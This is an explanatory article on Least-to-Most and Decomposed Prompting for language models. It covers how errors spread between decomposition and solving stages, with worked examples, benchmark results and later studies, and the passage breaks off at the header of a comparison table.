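# Least-to-Most and Decomposed Prompting, and How Errors Spread Between Their Stages

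## Why split a question into smaller ones

Least-to-Most prompting and Decomposed Prompting help a language model answer questions that are too hard for it to answer in one go. Both methods split the question into smaller ones, have the model answer those, and assemble the final answer from the results. They work only through the text given to the model, with no retraining. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first method, in which a model lists easier subproblems and then solves them in order, with its earlier answers in view. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the second, in which one prompt splits the task and passes each piece to a separate prompt, model or program for that kind of piece.

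Splitting a question also creates more places for errors. If one smaller question gets a wrong answer, or is missing from the list, every later step that relies on it can be wrong too.

### Calls, contexts and exemplars

A program uses a language model by sending it a piece of text, the prompt, and receiving the text that the model writes in reply. One such exchange is a call. Calls do not remember each other. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, a developer who wants to continue a conversation has by default to send the whole of it again with each request. (A beta option now stores the conversation for a few minutes.)

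The context of a call is all the text the model can use while it writes. Anthropic's *Context windows* includes the reply itself in this definition, so the model can use a number from its third sentence when it writes its tenth. It can use a number from a different call only if somebody copies that number into the prompt. Contexts were also smaller in 2022, when Zhou and colleagues worked with limits of around 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic's models now accept 200,000 or more.

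An exemplar is a worked example that a person puts in the prompt to show the model what to do. In standard few-shot prompting, each exemplar is a question followed directly by its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this fails. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, and the model answers that 27 are left. When the exemplar's answer is rewritten to include its arithmetic, the model writes out its own steps (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9) and gets the question right. In this method, called chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt leads the model to write intermediate steps before its answer, all in one call. It raised accuracy from 16% to 47% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

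The reasoning steps have to come before the answer to help. When Wei and colleagues had their models write the reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots did not improve accuracy either. The written steps most likely help because each one is in the context by the time the model needs it.

The experiments of 2022 used models that needed exemplars more than current ones do. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that for strong models such as the Qwen2.5 series, chain-of-thought exemplars mostly set the format of the answer and did not improve mathematical reasoning over a bare instruction to reason step by step. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B still gained a lot from them. As of 2026, some models reason without being prompted to. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists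 several Claude models on which thinking is always on and the model decides how much to think.

### Questions harder than the exemplars

Easy-to-hard generalization means solving questions harder than the examples in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues designed Least-to-Most prompting to improve it, and for maths problems they measured difficulty by the number of steps in the solution.

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that chain-of-thought prompting becomes less accurate as problems need more steps. Given a single exemplar with a two-step solution, code-davinci-002, a model of the GPT-3 family, solved 77% of the two-step problems in GSM8K, 67% of the three-step ones, 59% of those with four steps and 39% of those with five or more.

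Some of that fall comes from errors accumulating over more steps. If a model gets each step right a little under 88% of the time, independently of the others, it will get two steps right 77% of the time, three steps 67%, four steps 59% and five steps just over half the time. Up to four steps, code-davinci-002's accuracy almost exactly matched this prediction, so a fixed error rate per step can explain the fall without assuming that longer problems confused the model. Its accuracy was well below the prediction only in the last group, which also contains problems with more than five steps.

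Last-letter concatenation is a simpler task that gives clearer evidence of a real failure to generalize. The model takes the last letter of each word in a list and joins them, so "think, machine" gives "ke". In Zhou and colleagues' tests, chain-of-thought prompting with exemplars of two and three words got 84% of four-word lists right but only 32% of twelve-word lists. If the error rate per word had stayed the same, accuracy on the twelve-word lists would have been about 60%, so the model became less reliable on each word as the lists grew further beyond the length of the exemplars. Using eight exemplars raised accuracy on twelve-word lists only to 38%.

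The number of steps a question takes is a fair measure of its difficulty on GSM8K but a poor one on MATH, a harder maths benchmark. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) rated questions by how well thousands of language models did on them. The number of steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with that rating on GSM8K and −0.08 on MATH.

Kordi and colleagues studied the same problem in training, which adjusts the model itself and not just its prompt. They sorted each of six datasets into ten bands of difficulty, trained models on one band and tested them on the others. Gains carried over best to neighbouring bands and shrank with distance, in some cases until the model did worse than it had with no extra training. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) got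 a more hopeful result when difficulty meant length. Models trained on short chains of steps went on to solve longer ones, but writing out the current state of the problem as they went was crucial. The two findings are compatible, since the bands of Kordi and colleagues mostly do not track length.

If a model is reliable on questions of one or two steps, a person can split a five-step question into several of those, or have the model do it. Zhou and colleagues found that nearly all the GSM8K problems that Least-to-Most prompting got wrong could be solved once a person wrote the split by hand. That is encouraging, but it also means that much of the difficulty lies in splitting the question well. Developers have also had a more everyday reason to split tasks. Anthropic's *Chain complex prompts for stronger performance*, guidance from 2025 that the company has since replaced, recommended separate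 prompts because a model can miss things when a single prompt asks for several distinct steps.

### The café problem

The Least-to-Most paper includes an exemplar small enough to work by hand. A café charges $2 for a cappuccino, $3 for an iced tea, $1.50 for a latte and $1 for an espresso. Sandy orders three cappuccinos, two iced teas, two lattes and two espressos. How much change does she get from a twenty-dollar bill?

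| Step | Calculation | Results it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cappuccinos | 3 × $2 = $6 | none |
| Iced teas | 2 × $3 = $6 | none |
| Lattes | 2 × $1.50 = $3 | none |
| Espressos | 2 × $1 = $2 | none |
| Total | $6 + $6 + $3 + $2 = $17 | all four products |
| Change | $20 − $17 = $3 | the total |

A computation graph is a diagram with one node for each step and an arrow wherever one step needs another's result. The graph of the café problem has six nodes, for the four products, the total and the change. An arrow runs from each product to the total, and another runs from the total to the change. No arrows connect the products to each other, so they form four separate branches that merge at the total instead of a single line.

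The steps can still be done one after another, in any order that puts each step after the ones it needs. There are 24 such orders, including the one in the table (cappuccinos, iced teas, lattes, espressos, total, change). The four products could also be computed at the same time.

Chain-of-thought prompting handles all six steps in one call. A method that splits the question can instead run the work in stages, each with its own call or calls. Here one call might write the list of smaller questions, which is the decomposing stage, and further calls might answer them, which is the solving stage. An interface is the point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. Aalto University's *Working with LLMs*, a course that teaches this way of chaining prompts, compares it to an assembly line. Calls do not remember each other, so only the text that a person or program copies across an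 interface reaches the next stage.

That makes the contents of the list important, and the list that Zhou and colleagues wrote for the café problem has a gap. It includes questions about the cost of the cappuccinos, the iced teas, the espressos and all the drinks together, but not the lattes. A solver with the original problem in its context can still work out the cost of the lattes on its way to the total. A solver that received only the answers to the first three questions would add $6, $6 and $2, get $14, and conclude that Sandy is owed $6 in change.

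### When one step is wrong

Error propagation occurs when a mistake in one step makes later steps, and therefore the final answer, wrong. Suppose the model wrongly calculates the cost of the cappuccinos as $5. The total becomes $16 and the change $4. The addition and subtraction are both correct, so checking either on its own would not reveal the mistake. The costs of the iced teas, lattes and espressos are unaffected because they don't depend on the cost of the cappuccinos.

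Errors can also cancel. With cappuccinos at $7 and iced teas at $5, the total is still $17, so the answer is right even though the reasoning is wrong. This happens, but not often. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which the model LaMDA 137B had reached the correct answer on GSM8K, and two had done so by coincidence. Of 50 solutions with wrong answers, 46% were wrong only because of a minor slip, such as a miscalculation or one missing step.

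Liang and colleagues proved that the error on a long task is at most the sum of the errors on its single steps, multiplied by a factor that does not depend on the number of steps. They also constructed a task on which the error grows in proportion to that sum, because every single-step error reaches the final answer. The café problem is close to this case, since a mistake in any one product changes the result unless a second mistake offsets it.

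A missing step can do as much damage as a wrong one. In an early version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues accidentally left the last step out of the café problem in one of their chain-of-thought prompts, so the solution stopped at the total and gave 17 as the answer. With that prompt, code-davinci-002 scored 62.77% on GSM8K. After they corrected the exemplar, which was one of four in the prompt, it scored 68.61%. The same mistake did no harm in a prompt that gave answers without reasoning (18.65% with the mistake, 17.06% without). Presumably the model had been imitating the incomplete reasoning in the chain-of-thought prompt.

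### Two criticisms of splitting into stages

*Skills-in-Context* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a rival method in which the prompt shows a model some basic skills and examples of combining them, and the model then solves the whole problem in one call. The paper also made two criticisms of Least-to-Most and Decomposed Prompting, which are the best-known objections to those methods.

One objection, from Chen and colleagues, is that both methods usually break a problem into "a linear sequence of subproblems", which makes them less applicable to tasks with complicated computation graphs, such as multiplying long numbers. But the steps of a branching graph can still be put in sequence, as the six steps of the café problem show. So the objection must be that for larger graphs, a good sequence is hard to find or hard to demonstrate in exemplars.

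They also criticized the use of several distinct stages, writing that decomposing and solving within one continuous output "could alleviate the error propagation" that comes with them. A single call has no handoff between stages where a detail such as the latte can be lost. But later steps still depend on earlier ones, and the exemplar that stopped at $17 caused errors in a prompt with only one stage.

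## How Least-to-Most prompting works

Least-to-Most prompting first decomposes a problem and then solves it, using a separate prompt for each stage. Zhou and colleagues, who presented the method at ICLR in 2023, borrowed the name from educational psychology, where it means using a graded series of prompts to help a student learn a skill.

An example in their paper concerns a water slide. Amy takes 4 minutes to climb to the top and 1 minute to slide down, and the slide closes in 15 minutes. How many times can she slide before it closes? The method goes through these steps:

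1. A program builds the decomposition prompt. It contains fixed exemplars, each showing a question and the easier questions that lead to it, followed by the new question.
2. The model replies with an ordered list of subproblems. Amy's list has one entry, which asks how long each trip takes.
3. The program puts the original question at the end of the list.
4. The program builds a solving prompt from three parts: a second set of fixed exemplars, which show how to answer subproblems; the questions answered so far, with the model's answers; and the next question on the list. The middle part is empty the first time.
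5. The model answers, and the program adds the question and answer to the middle part. It repeats this until the list runs out. The last answer is the answer to the original question.

The first solving call works out that a trip takes 4 + 1 = 5 minutes. The second call has that answer in its context and only needs to divide 15 by 5 to get 3. In pseudocode:

```
subproblems = MODEL(decomposition_exemplars + question)
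list = subproblems, then question        # original question last
history = facts                          # e.g. Amy's times; may be empty

for each q in list:
    answer = MODEL(solving_exemplars + history + q)
    history = history + q + answer

return answer
```

The program copies text from one call to the next without checking it. The facts of a word problem come before the first subproblem and stay in the prompt for every solving call. Each prompt also includes all the earlier answers, even those the current subproblem doesn't need. Because each prompt contains the previous reply, the solving calls have to run one after another, even when two subproblems are independent.

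A person has to write both sets of exemplars. The first set shows only how to split questions and the second shows only how to answer them.

### Last letters, call by call

Last-letter concatenation, the task of joining the last letters of a list of words, is a simple example of the method. The decomposition prompt has a single exemplar, which breaks "think, machine, learning" into "think", then "think, machine", then the full list. Each sublist is one word longer than the one before. The final sublist is the original question, so the program doesn't need to add that question at the end.

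Suppose the new question is "think, machine, learning". The one-word sublist needs no joining, so the solution in the table below starts with the two-word sublist.

| Call | Question at the end of the prompt | What the model works out |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposing | think, machine, learning | the three sublists |
| Solving | think, machine | "k" and "e" give "ke" |
| Solving | think, machine, learning | the earlier answer "ke" and the new letter "g" give "keg" |

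The last call takes "ke" from the previous answer and adds one new letter, without extracting the final letters of "think" and "machine" again.

The model picks up this habit from the two exemplars in the solving prompt, which use the same words. The first is a base case: it finds the last letters of "think" and "machine" directly and joins them. The second is a recursive step, meaning that it solves a problem by using the answer to a slightly smaller one. It starts from the fact that "think, machine" gives "ke" and adds the "g" of "learning". If f is the answer for a list and last(w) is the last letter of a word, then the exemplars show

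f(w₁, w₂) = last(w₁) + last(w₂)

f(w₁, …, wₙ) = f(w₁, …, wₙ₋₁) + last(wₙ)

where + joins letters. Those two lines cover a list of any length. With "theory" as a fourth word, the next call would join "keg" and "y" to get "kegy", and it would be doing the same amount of new work as the call before it.

The chain-of-thought prompt in the comparison used the same two lists as the least-to-most prompt, and the first exemplar was identical. Its second exemplar solved "think, machine, learning" from scratch by finding "k", "e" and "g" and joining all three at once. A model that imitates this on a twelve-word list has to join twelve letters at once, after seeing examples with only two and three.

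Zhou and colleagues tested both prompts on code-davinci-002. They drew random words from Wiktionary and made 500 lists of each length.

| Words in the list | Chain-of-thought prompting | Least-to-Most prompting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% |

Standard prompting got none of the lists right. With 500 lists per length, chance could explain a gap of a few points but not one of 42. The accuracy of Least-to-Most prompting still fell by 20 points as the lists grew from four words to twelve. The decomposer split every list correctly, so all of those errors arose in the solving calls.

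However, unlike the chain-of-thought prompt, Least-to-Most prompting used both separate calls and an exemplar that reuses an earlier answer, so these figures cannot show how much each contributed.

Researchers still use the task to test small open models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, included it among seven tasks whose number of steps they could increase, and found that accuracy dropped steeply as they added steps. They tested models of up to about 8 billion parameters, and the newest, Qwen3-8B, did much better than the others on several tasks.

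Larger models can also lose accuracy as the input gets longer, at least on some lookups. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on finding one item in a sequence. With numbers, all three fell below 50% accuracy at 32 items and below 10% at 100. With letters, they stayed above 88% at 32 items and above 65% at 100. This is a different task from joining last letters, but it is relevant to Least-to-Most prompting, where each call has to find the latest answer in a prompt that keeps growing.

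### Longer commands than any in training

The method's most striking result was on SCAN, a benchmark that pairs commands in simplified English with the sequences of actions that carry them out, such as "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. A small grammar generates all 20,910 pairs, according to *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019). Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni released SCAN in 2018 to test whether neural networks that had learned the parts of a language could understand new combinations of them.

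*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that the models Lake and Baroni trained were almost perfect when the test commands were a random sample, but very poor when the test commands needed longer action sequences than the training ones. In the second setup, called the length split, the training commands need at most 22 actions and the test commands at least 24 (*Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks*, 2021). The length split tests easy-to-hard generalization, with difficulty measured by length.

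Take the command "jump around left thrice after walk". "Around left" means turning left and doing the action, four times over, and "after" means that the walking comes first. A decomposition in the style of the paper's exemplars would produce this list:

- "jump left" is a turn and a jump, 2 actions.
- "jump around left" is that four times, 8 actions.
- "jump around left thrice" is that three times, 24 actions.
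- "walk" is 1 action.
- The whole command is the walk followed by the 24 actions, 25 in all.

This command has 25 actions, which puts it in the split's test set. No step in the list is harder than repeating or joining results the model has already worked out.

Zhou and colleagues wrote 8 exemplars that show how to split a command and 14 that show how to translate one into actions. To keep the prompts short, they had the model write repeated actions as Python-style multiplication, which an ordinary script then expanded. Their chain-of-thought prompt used the same 14 translation exemplars without the splitting, so SCAN is a fairer test of decomposition than the last-letter task.

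On the length split, code-davinci-002 scored 99.7% with Least-to-Most prompting, 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting and 16.7% with standard prompting, so written reasoning alone did not help. With Least-to-Most prompting, the model also scored at least 99% on the other splits. Two other OpenAI models improved greatly but fell far short of solving the benchmark. text-davinci-002 reached 76.0% on a sample of 100 commands, and code-davinci-001 reached 60.7%.

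The paper contrasts its 14 exemplars with the more than 15,000 training examples that specialized SCAN models needed. That comparison is a little generous to least-to-most prompting. It leaves out the 8 splitting exemplars, and it ignores that a trained model has to learn the grammar from data, while a person who already knows the grammar can choose a few exemplars that together cover every construction and show how to take a command apart. The result does show that code-davinci-002 could apply the rules reliably at lengths where it otherwise failed, once it had a way to build long answers from short ones.

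Several of the same researchers then turned to CFQ, a benchmark in which a model turns questions into database queries. Its language is less artificial, and handling it took more work. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had the model analyse the grammar of each question, then used that analysis to choose suitable exemplars. They set a new best score with 1% of the training data that earlier approaches used.

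### Questions about a passage

Zhou and colleagues used the part of DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, that needs arithmetic or counting. Suppose a report of a football game mentions field goals of 23, 41 and 38 yards, and the question asks how much longer the longest was than the shortest. The subproblems are to find the length of the longest (41 yards) and the shortest (23 yards). Subtracting the second from the first then answers the original question (18 yards). Many of DROP's passages are reports of American football games, and the paper gives separate scores for those.

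| Method, with code-davinci-002 | Non-football questions | Football questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 58.78% | 62.73% |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 74.77% | 59.56% |
| Least-to-Most prompting | 82.45% | 73.42% |

On DROP's football questions, Least-to-Most prompting beat chain-of-thought prompting by almost 14 points, a larger lead than on the other questions. Some of that lead arose because chain-of-thought prompting did worse on football questions than standard prompting, which uses exemplars with no reasoning. Compared with standard prompting, Least-to-Most prompting gained about 11 points on football questions and 24 on the rest. The paper attributes the large gains on DROP to the fact that most of its problems are trivial to decompose.

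### Where the difficulty lies

The main limit of the method, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, is that decomposition prompts transfer poorly from one domain to another. Exemplars that split maths word problems do not teach a model to split a common-sense question such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, which depends on when Aristotle lived and when laptops were invented. Somebody has to write new exemplars for each kind of question.

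Splitting a problem into subproblems can also be hard within a single domain, and the Least-to-Most paper gives GSM8K as an example. When code-davinci-002 wrote its own splits, it scored less than two points higher with Least-to-Most prompting than with chain-of-thought prompting. With hand-written splits, it solved nearly all the problems that Least-to-Most prompting had got wrong.

Every list of words splits in the same way, a SCAN command splits according to its grammar, and DROP questions mostly ask for two or three numbers and a sum. Least-to-Most prompting gained most on these tasks, where the first stage was easy, and least on GSM8K, where every story needs its own split. The best-known figures for the method therefore mainly measure how well a model solves small steps in order when a good list of steps is easy to produce.

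The GSM8K observation shows that code-davinci-002 could usually do the arithmetic that remained once a word problem had been correctly decomposed. It gives only limited support to the idea that splitting is the hard part of reasoning and solving is the easy part, because the right decomposition of a word problem contains much of its solution. In the café problem, someone who asks what the lattes cost, then what all the drinks cost, then how much change is left from twenty dollars has only the arithmetic left to do. The Least-to-Most paper makes much the same point, that a person who can break a maths problem into parts they can solve has essentially solved it.

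Later experiments have tried to separate the two abilities, and one approach is to study the model's internal components. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes switching off selected attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, on word problems that the model normally solves. In 91% of the resulting failures, the model had read the problem correctly but applied the wrong operations or left some out. When the experimenters switched off an equal number of other heads at random, that share was 10%, and most of the failures were misreadings and arithmetic errors. Choosing the operations thus seems to depend partly on components specific to that step.

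Other studies found that the arithmetic fails more often. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 solutions per problem from small Qwen2.5 models on 500 high-school maths problems. GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether each solution contained all the essential steps and, if so, whether the model had carried them out correctly. Even the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a valid plan for most problems. The larger models' advantage was in carrying out the plan.

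*Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) reports similar evidence for LLaDA, a model that fills in its whole answer over several passes instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA received a written plan before answering. Of 169 GSM8K problems it still got wrong, 100 had a correct plan but a wrong calculation. On GSM8K, the plans also made one correct answer wrong for every three wrong answers they corrected.

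These findings conflict less with the 2022 ones than they first appear to. The models in both studies were small, and small models make more arithmetic mistakes. Qin and colleagues also set an easier test of planning. A solution passed if the necessary steps appeared anywhere in it, whereas a Least-to-Most decomposer has to name them before it has seen any intermediate result. On the hardest problems, their conclusion is close to that of Zhou and colleagues. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for correct answers, made them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, but did not enable them to solve any new ones in the test set. Qin and colleagues attribute this to weak planning, and suspect that planning would be a much bigger obstacle in competition maths.

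Stronger models have less need for hand-written exemplars. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a decomposer trained to split a question into sub-questions, without solving them, from a plain instruction. The solver then gets the original question and all the sub-questions together, whereas Least-to-Most prompting gives it one sub-question at a time.

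A good open model can often split a question into subquestions without special training. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct decompose questions that need several facts in a row. The researchers read 120 of these decompositions, 20 from each of six datasets, and judged most of them usable. Weaker models were less reliable. For the main experiments, the researchers used only decompositions that people had verified, so that bad ones would not distort the comparison.

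With the splits controlled, their main finding was that breaking a question down does not supply a fact the model never learned, although it does make the model more willing to say it doesn't know. In Least-to-Most prompting, the same model answers every question on the list, so even a well-written list can't supply a fact the model lacks.

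## How Decomposed Prompting works

Decomposed Prompting gives each kind of subproblem its own handler, which can be a prompt, a model or a program. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues took the idea from software libraries, where many programs share the same small functions. Least-to-Most prompting instead uses one model and the same solving prompt for every subproblem.

The decomposer is a prompt whose exemplars each pair a complex question with a prompting program. A prompting program is a sequence of triples (f₁, Q₁, A₁), …, (fₖ, Qₖ, Aₖ), where f names a function, Q is the sub-query for that function's handler and A is the handler's answer. For a new question, the model writes only the next function name and sub-query. A controller, which is plain code, passes the sub-query to the right handler, adds the answer to the decomposer's prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model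 writes an end marker instead of a function name. The last answer, Aₖ, is the answer to the original question.

```
history = question

repeat:
    f, Q = DECOMPOSER(decomposer_exemplars + history)
    if f is the end marker: return the last answer
    replace references such as #1 in Q with earlier answers
    A = HANDLER[f](Q)          # once per list item if marked "foreach"
    history = history + (f, Q, A)
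```

Suppose the question is "Concatenate the first letter of every word in Jack Ryan", with a space between the letters. The decomposer and the handlers build this program:

| Step | Function | Sub-query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | split | What are the words in "Jack Ryan"? | ["Jack", "Ryan"] |
| 2 | str_pos, foreach | What is the first letter of #1? | ["J", "R"] |
| 3 | merge | Concatenate #2 with spaces. | "J R" |
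| 4 | end marker | | |

Here #1 and #2 stand for the answers to steps 1 and 2. The foreach instruction makes the controller send the sub-query once for each item in the list, so the str_pos handler gets one query about "Jack" and another about "Ryan". Only the decomposer has the original question in its context.

### Harder steps, longer inputs and outside tools

Khot and colleagues extended this loop in three ways. First, if a sub-task is too hard for one call, its handler can be another decomposer. For example, picking a letter out of a word is hard for language models, probably because they process text as tokens rather than letters, so the str_pos handler splits the job again. To find the fourth letter of "Herbert", it calls the split handler to get the letters with their positions, (H, 1), (e, 2), (r, 3), (b, 4) and so on, and then calls another handler to get the letter at position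 4. The same split handler also splits names into words.

This reliability requires many calls. With str_pos broken down this way, the Jack Ryan question takes 16 calls if a language model does every step: four by the main decomposer, one each by split and merge, and five for each of the two letters.

A handler can also recursively call the decomposer it belongs to. Khot and colleagues used this to reverse lists. The decomposer cuts a list of four or more items in half, sends each half back to the reversal prompt and joins the results with the second half first. Lists of three or fewer items go to an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. For "driving license, button, packet, identity card, shoe", the reversed halves are "button, driving license" and "shoe, identity card, packet", which join to give "shoe, identity card, packet, button, driving license".

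The paper gives the number of calls for this scheme as O(log n), where n is the length of the list. The depth of the recursion does grow logarithmically, but the total number of calls grows in proportion to the length. Reversing a ten-item list this way uses the reversal prompt seven times, at three levels. Taking off one item at a time and reversing the rest uses it eight times, at eight levels. The main advantage of halving is that the two halves do not depend on each other, so they could be reversed at the same time.

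The remaining extension replaces a language model with a tool. If a sub-query needs a fact the model never learned, the handler can find documents with the search program Elasticsearch and have a model read the answer from them.

### Letters, lists and the written-out control

In the first experiment, text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model, had to join the letters at a given position in each name in a list. The exemplars used three names and the first, fourth or last letter. The tests used four or five names, or the third letter, which no exemplar used. Each test set had 100 questions, and Khot and colleagues averaged the results over three versions of every prompt.

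To test whether the handlers do better only because their prompts spell out more steps, Khot and colleagues wrote the same procedure out as one long chain of thought. Its exemplars list the words, number the letters of each word, pick the right letter and join the results. Khot and colleagues also added the letter-numbering to Least-to-Most prompting. The *DecomP* code released by the Allen Institute for AI includes a setting for running the chain-of-thought version.

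Decomposed Prompting beat all of these. Its accuracy stayed close to 100% as the lists got longer, while the chain-of-thought methods became noticeably less accurate. The ranking was the same for all three versions of the prompts.

Extra examples cannot explain the whole gap. In one published prompt set, the written-out chain has nine examples of picking a letter from a numbered list, while the handler for that step has only six. For joining letters, the chain and the handler have three examples each, and the handler has two more that join whole words. Khot and colleagues concluded that separate prompts teach hard sub-tasks more effectively. Their error analysis fits this, since both methods made the same kinds of mistake but the long chain made them more often. In one case, the model using the long chain correctly numbered the letters of "Sheila", with "e" third, but then gave the third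 letter as "i".

This is evidence against the suggestion by Chen and colleagues that fewer errors spread when a model decomposes and solves a problem in one continuous output. But it comes from one older model, on a task made of short, exact operations that suit separate handlers well.

For list reversal, the prompts had three exemplars with lists of three to five items, and the test lists had up to ten. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not generalize to longer lists at all, while the recursive version generalized much better. The written-out control failed here too, which Khot and colleagues blamed on a prompt that had become too long and convoluted. They ran this test on davinci-001 because the newer davinci-002 could already reverse the lists. Recursion can therefore make up for a weaker model's limits, but a better model can quickly remove the need for it.

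Researchers have since returned to recursion for problems that newer models find hard. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores a long prompt as a variable in a Python session and lets the model write code that cuts it up and calls a model on the pieces. The code can start thousands of calls in a loop, whereas a decomposer has to write out each sub-query or use foreach.

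On OOLONG-Pairs, a test that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long input, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone, 58.0 with one level of sub-calls, and 76.0 with three. But on the related OOLONG test, the open model Qwen3-Coder fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two. It often wrote code with syntax errors, and deeper recursion carried that problem into the sub-calls.

Choosing a good split was still difficult with recursion. On LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of long problems with interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of the problems alone, 50.6% as a recursive model, and 65.6% when Zhang and colleagues also gave it hints on how to decompose the tasks. On the maths problems, recursion cut its score from 26.0% to 5.6% without the hints but raised it to 32.0% with them.

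*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes recursion in which the model itself writes markers that open and close each call. A call starts a fresh context containing only the sub-question, and only the answer returns to the calling context. Information is divided as it is between a decomposer and its handlers, but the model's own output replaces the controller.

### Questions that need several facts

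CommaQA-E is a benchmark of questions about invented people and films, so a model has to find every fact in the passage, which also contains many irrelevant facts. A typical question is which awards went to films produced by people born in 1910. The decomposer first generates a question about who was born in 1910, then one about which films each of those people produced, then one about which awards each film won.

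The decomposer never needs the passage, so its prompt can be short. This mattered because Khot and colleagues had a limit of 2,049 tokens and had to shrink the dataset to fit at least four chain-of-thought exemplars. They tried one handler for all the sub-questions, then three handlers for different types of sub-question. Both versions beat chain-of-thought prompting, and the three-handler version did slightly better.

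On the benchmark's split with new combinations of relations, chain-of-thought prompting got worse and Decomposed Prompting got slightly better. Khot and colleagues attributed the improvement to easier relations in that split. Nearly all the remaining errors came from the handlers. In one, a handler listed only two of the three films a person had written, so the final answer lacked an award that the third film had won.

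Chen and colleagues later ran the comparison themselves on other models. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

| Model | Standard test, chain of thought | Standard test, Decomposed Prompting | New combinations, chain of thought | New combinations, Decomposed Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 27.0 | 32.0 | 30.8 | 40.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 44.0 | 58.0 | 38.2 | 66.6 |
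| ChatGPT | 55.0 | 64.0 | 46.4 | 73.5 |

Decomposed Prompting did better in every comparison, which is useful confirmation because the researchers were proposing a rival method. But it used 12 examples while chain-of-thought prompting used four, so some of its lead may come from the extra examples.

In the last main experiment, the system had to search for facts instead of being given a passage. Khot and colleagues used 300 questions from each of three benchmarks (2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA). In one exemplar, the question is in what country Lost Gravity, a roller coaster, was manufactured. The decomposer generates a sub-question about which company made it, and the search handler returns Mack Rides along with the documents it used. The decomposer then generates a sub-question about which country Mack Rides is from. A final handler receives the retrieved paragraphs and the original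 question, and answers "Germany".

This beat a model answering from memory on all three benchmarks. It also beat a stronger baseline, a single search that used the whole question as its query, except with code-davinci-002 on HotpotQA, where the two were about equal. Splitting the question helps here because a later search can include the name "Mack Rides", which is known only after the first sub-question is answered.

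The handlers could also be small models. Systems that used Flan-T5-XXL, an open model with 11 billion parameters, for the handlers scored about as well as systems that used only code-davinci-002. The decomposer still had to be a GPT-3-sized model, because smaller ones did not reliably write sub-queries in the required format.

### Reading the answer out of the reasoning

The paper's largest gains on maths problems came from a handler that only extracts the final answer from the model's reasoning. Programs that score chain-of-thought output usually look for the words "answer is" and take the number after them. If a model correctly works out that somebody needs 8 packs of gum for a month but stops without writing "answer is", the program finds no answer.

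Khot and colleagues left the reasoning unchanged and used a second GPT-3 call to extract the final answer from it. Accuracy rose from 78% to 95% on 200 problems from MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and from 36% to 50.6% on 300 problems from GSM8K.

The handler corrects format errors, where the reasoning reaches the right answer but the scoring program misses it. It does not correct wrong calculations or missing steps. The gain on GSM8K was far larger than the gain of under two points that Zhou and colleagues got from Least-to-Most prompting with a different model, so some of the differences between published chain-of-thought scores may come from how a program reads the answer.

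### Successive prompting, between the two methods

Chen and colleagues call both methods two-stage, meaning that they decompose a problem and then solve it. The term fits Least-to-Most prompting well, because it lists all the subproblems before solving any of them. It fits Decomposed Prompting only loosely, because decomposing and solving alternate, and the decomposer has every earlier answer in its context when it writes the next sub-query.

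The decomposer does not always use those answers. In the Jack Ryan program, the sub-queries refer to #1 and #2 and would read the same whatever the answers were, so the decomposer could have written them all at the start. In the roller coaster program it does use an answer, since the second sub-query contains the name Mack Rides.

Khot and colleagues also tried a version of the letter task in which the decomposer writes a separate question for each word, with the word in it. This version scored the same as the one with foreach. They noted that it is less affected by a handler returning a badly formatted list, but that the decomposer might skip or repeat a word.

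Successive prompting, a third method from 2022, falls between least-to-most and decomposed prompting. In *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions*, Dua, Gupta and colleagues (2022) had a model ask one simple question, answer it in a separate call, and then choose the next question after seeing the earlier answers. Suppose the question is who kicked the longest field goal in the first half of a football game. The model asks for all the first-half field goals (12, 42 and 33 yards), then for the longest of these (42), then for who kicked it (Matt Bryant). It then writes that there are no more questions and gives the final answer.

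| | Least-to-Most | Successive prompting | Decomposed Prompting |
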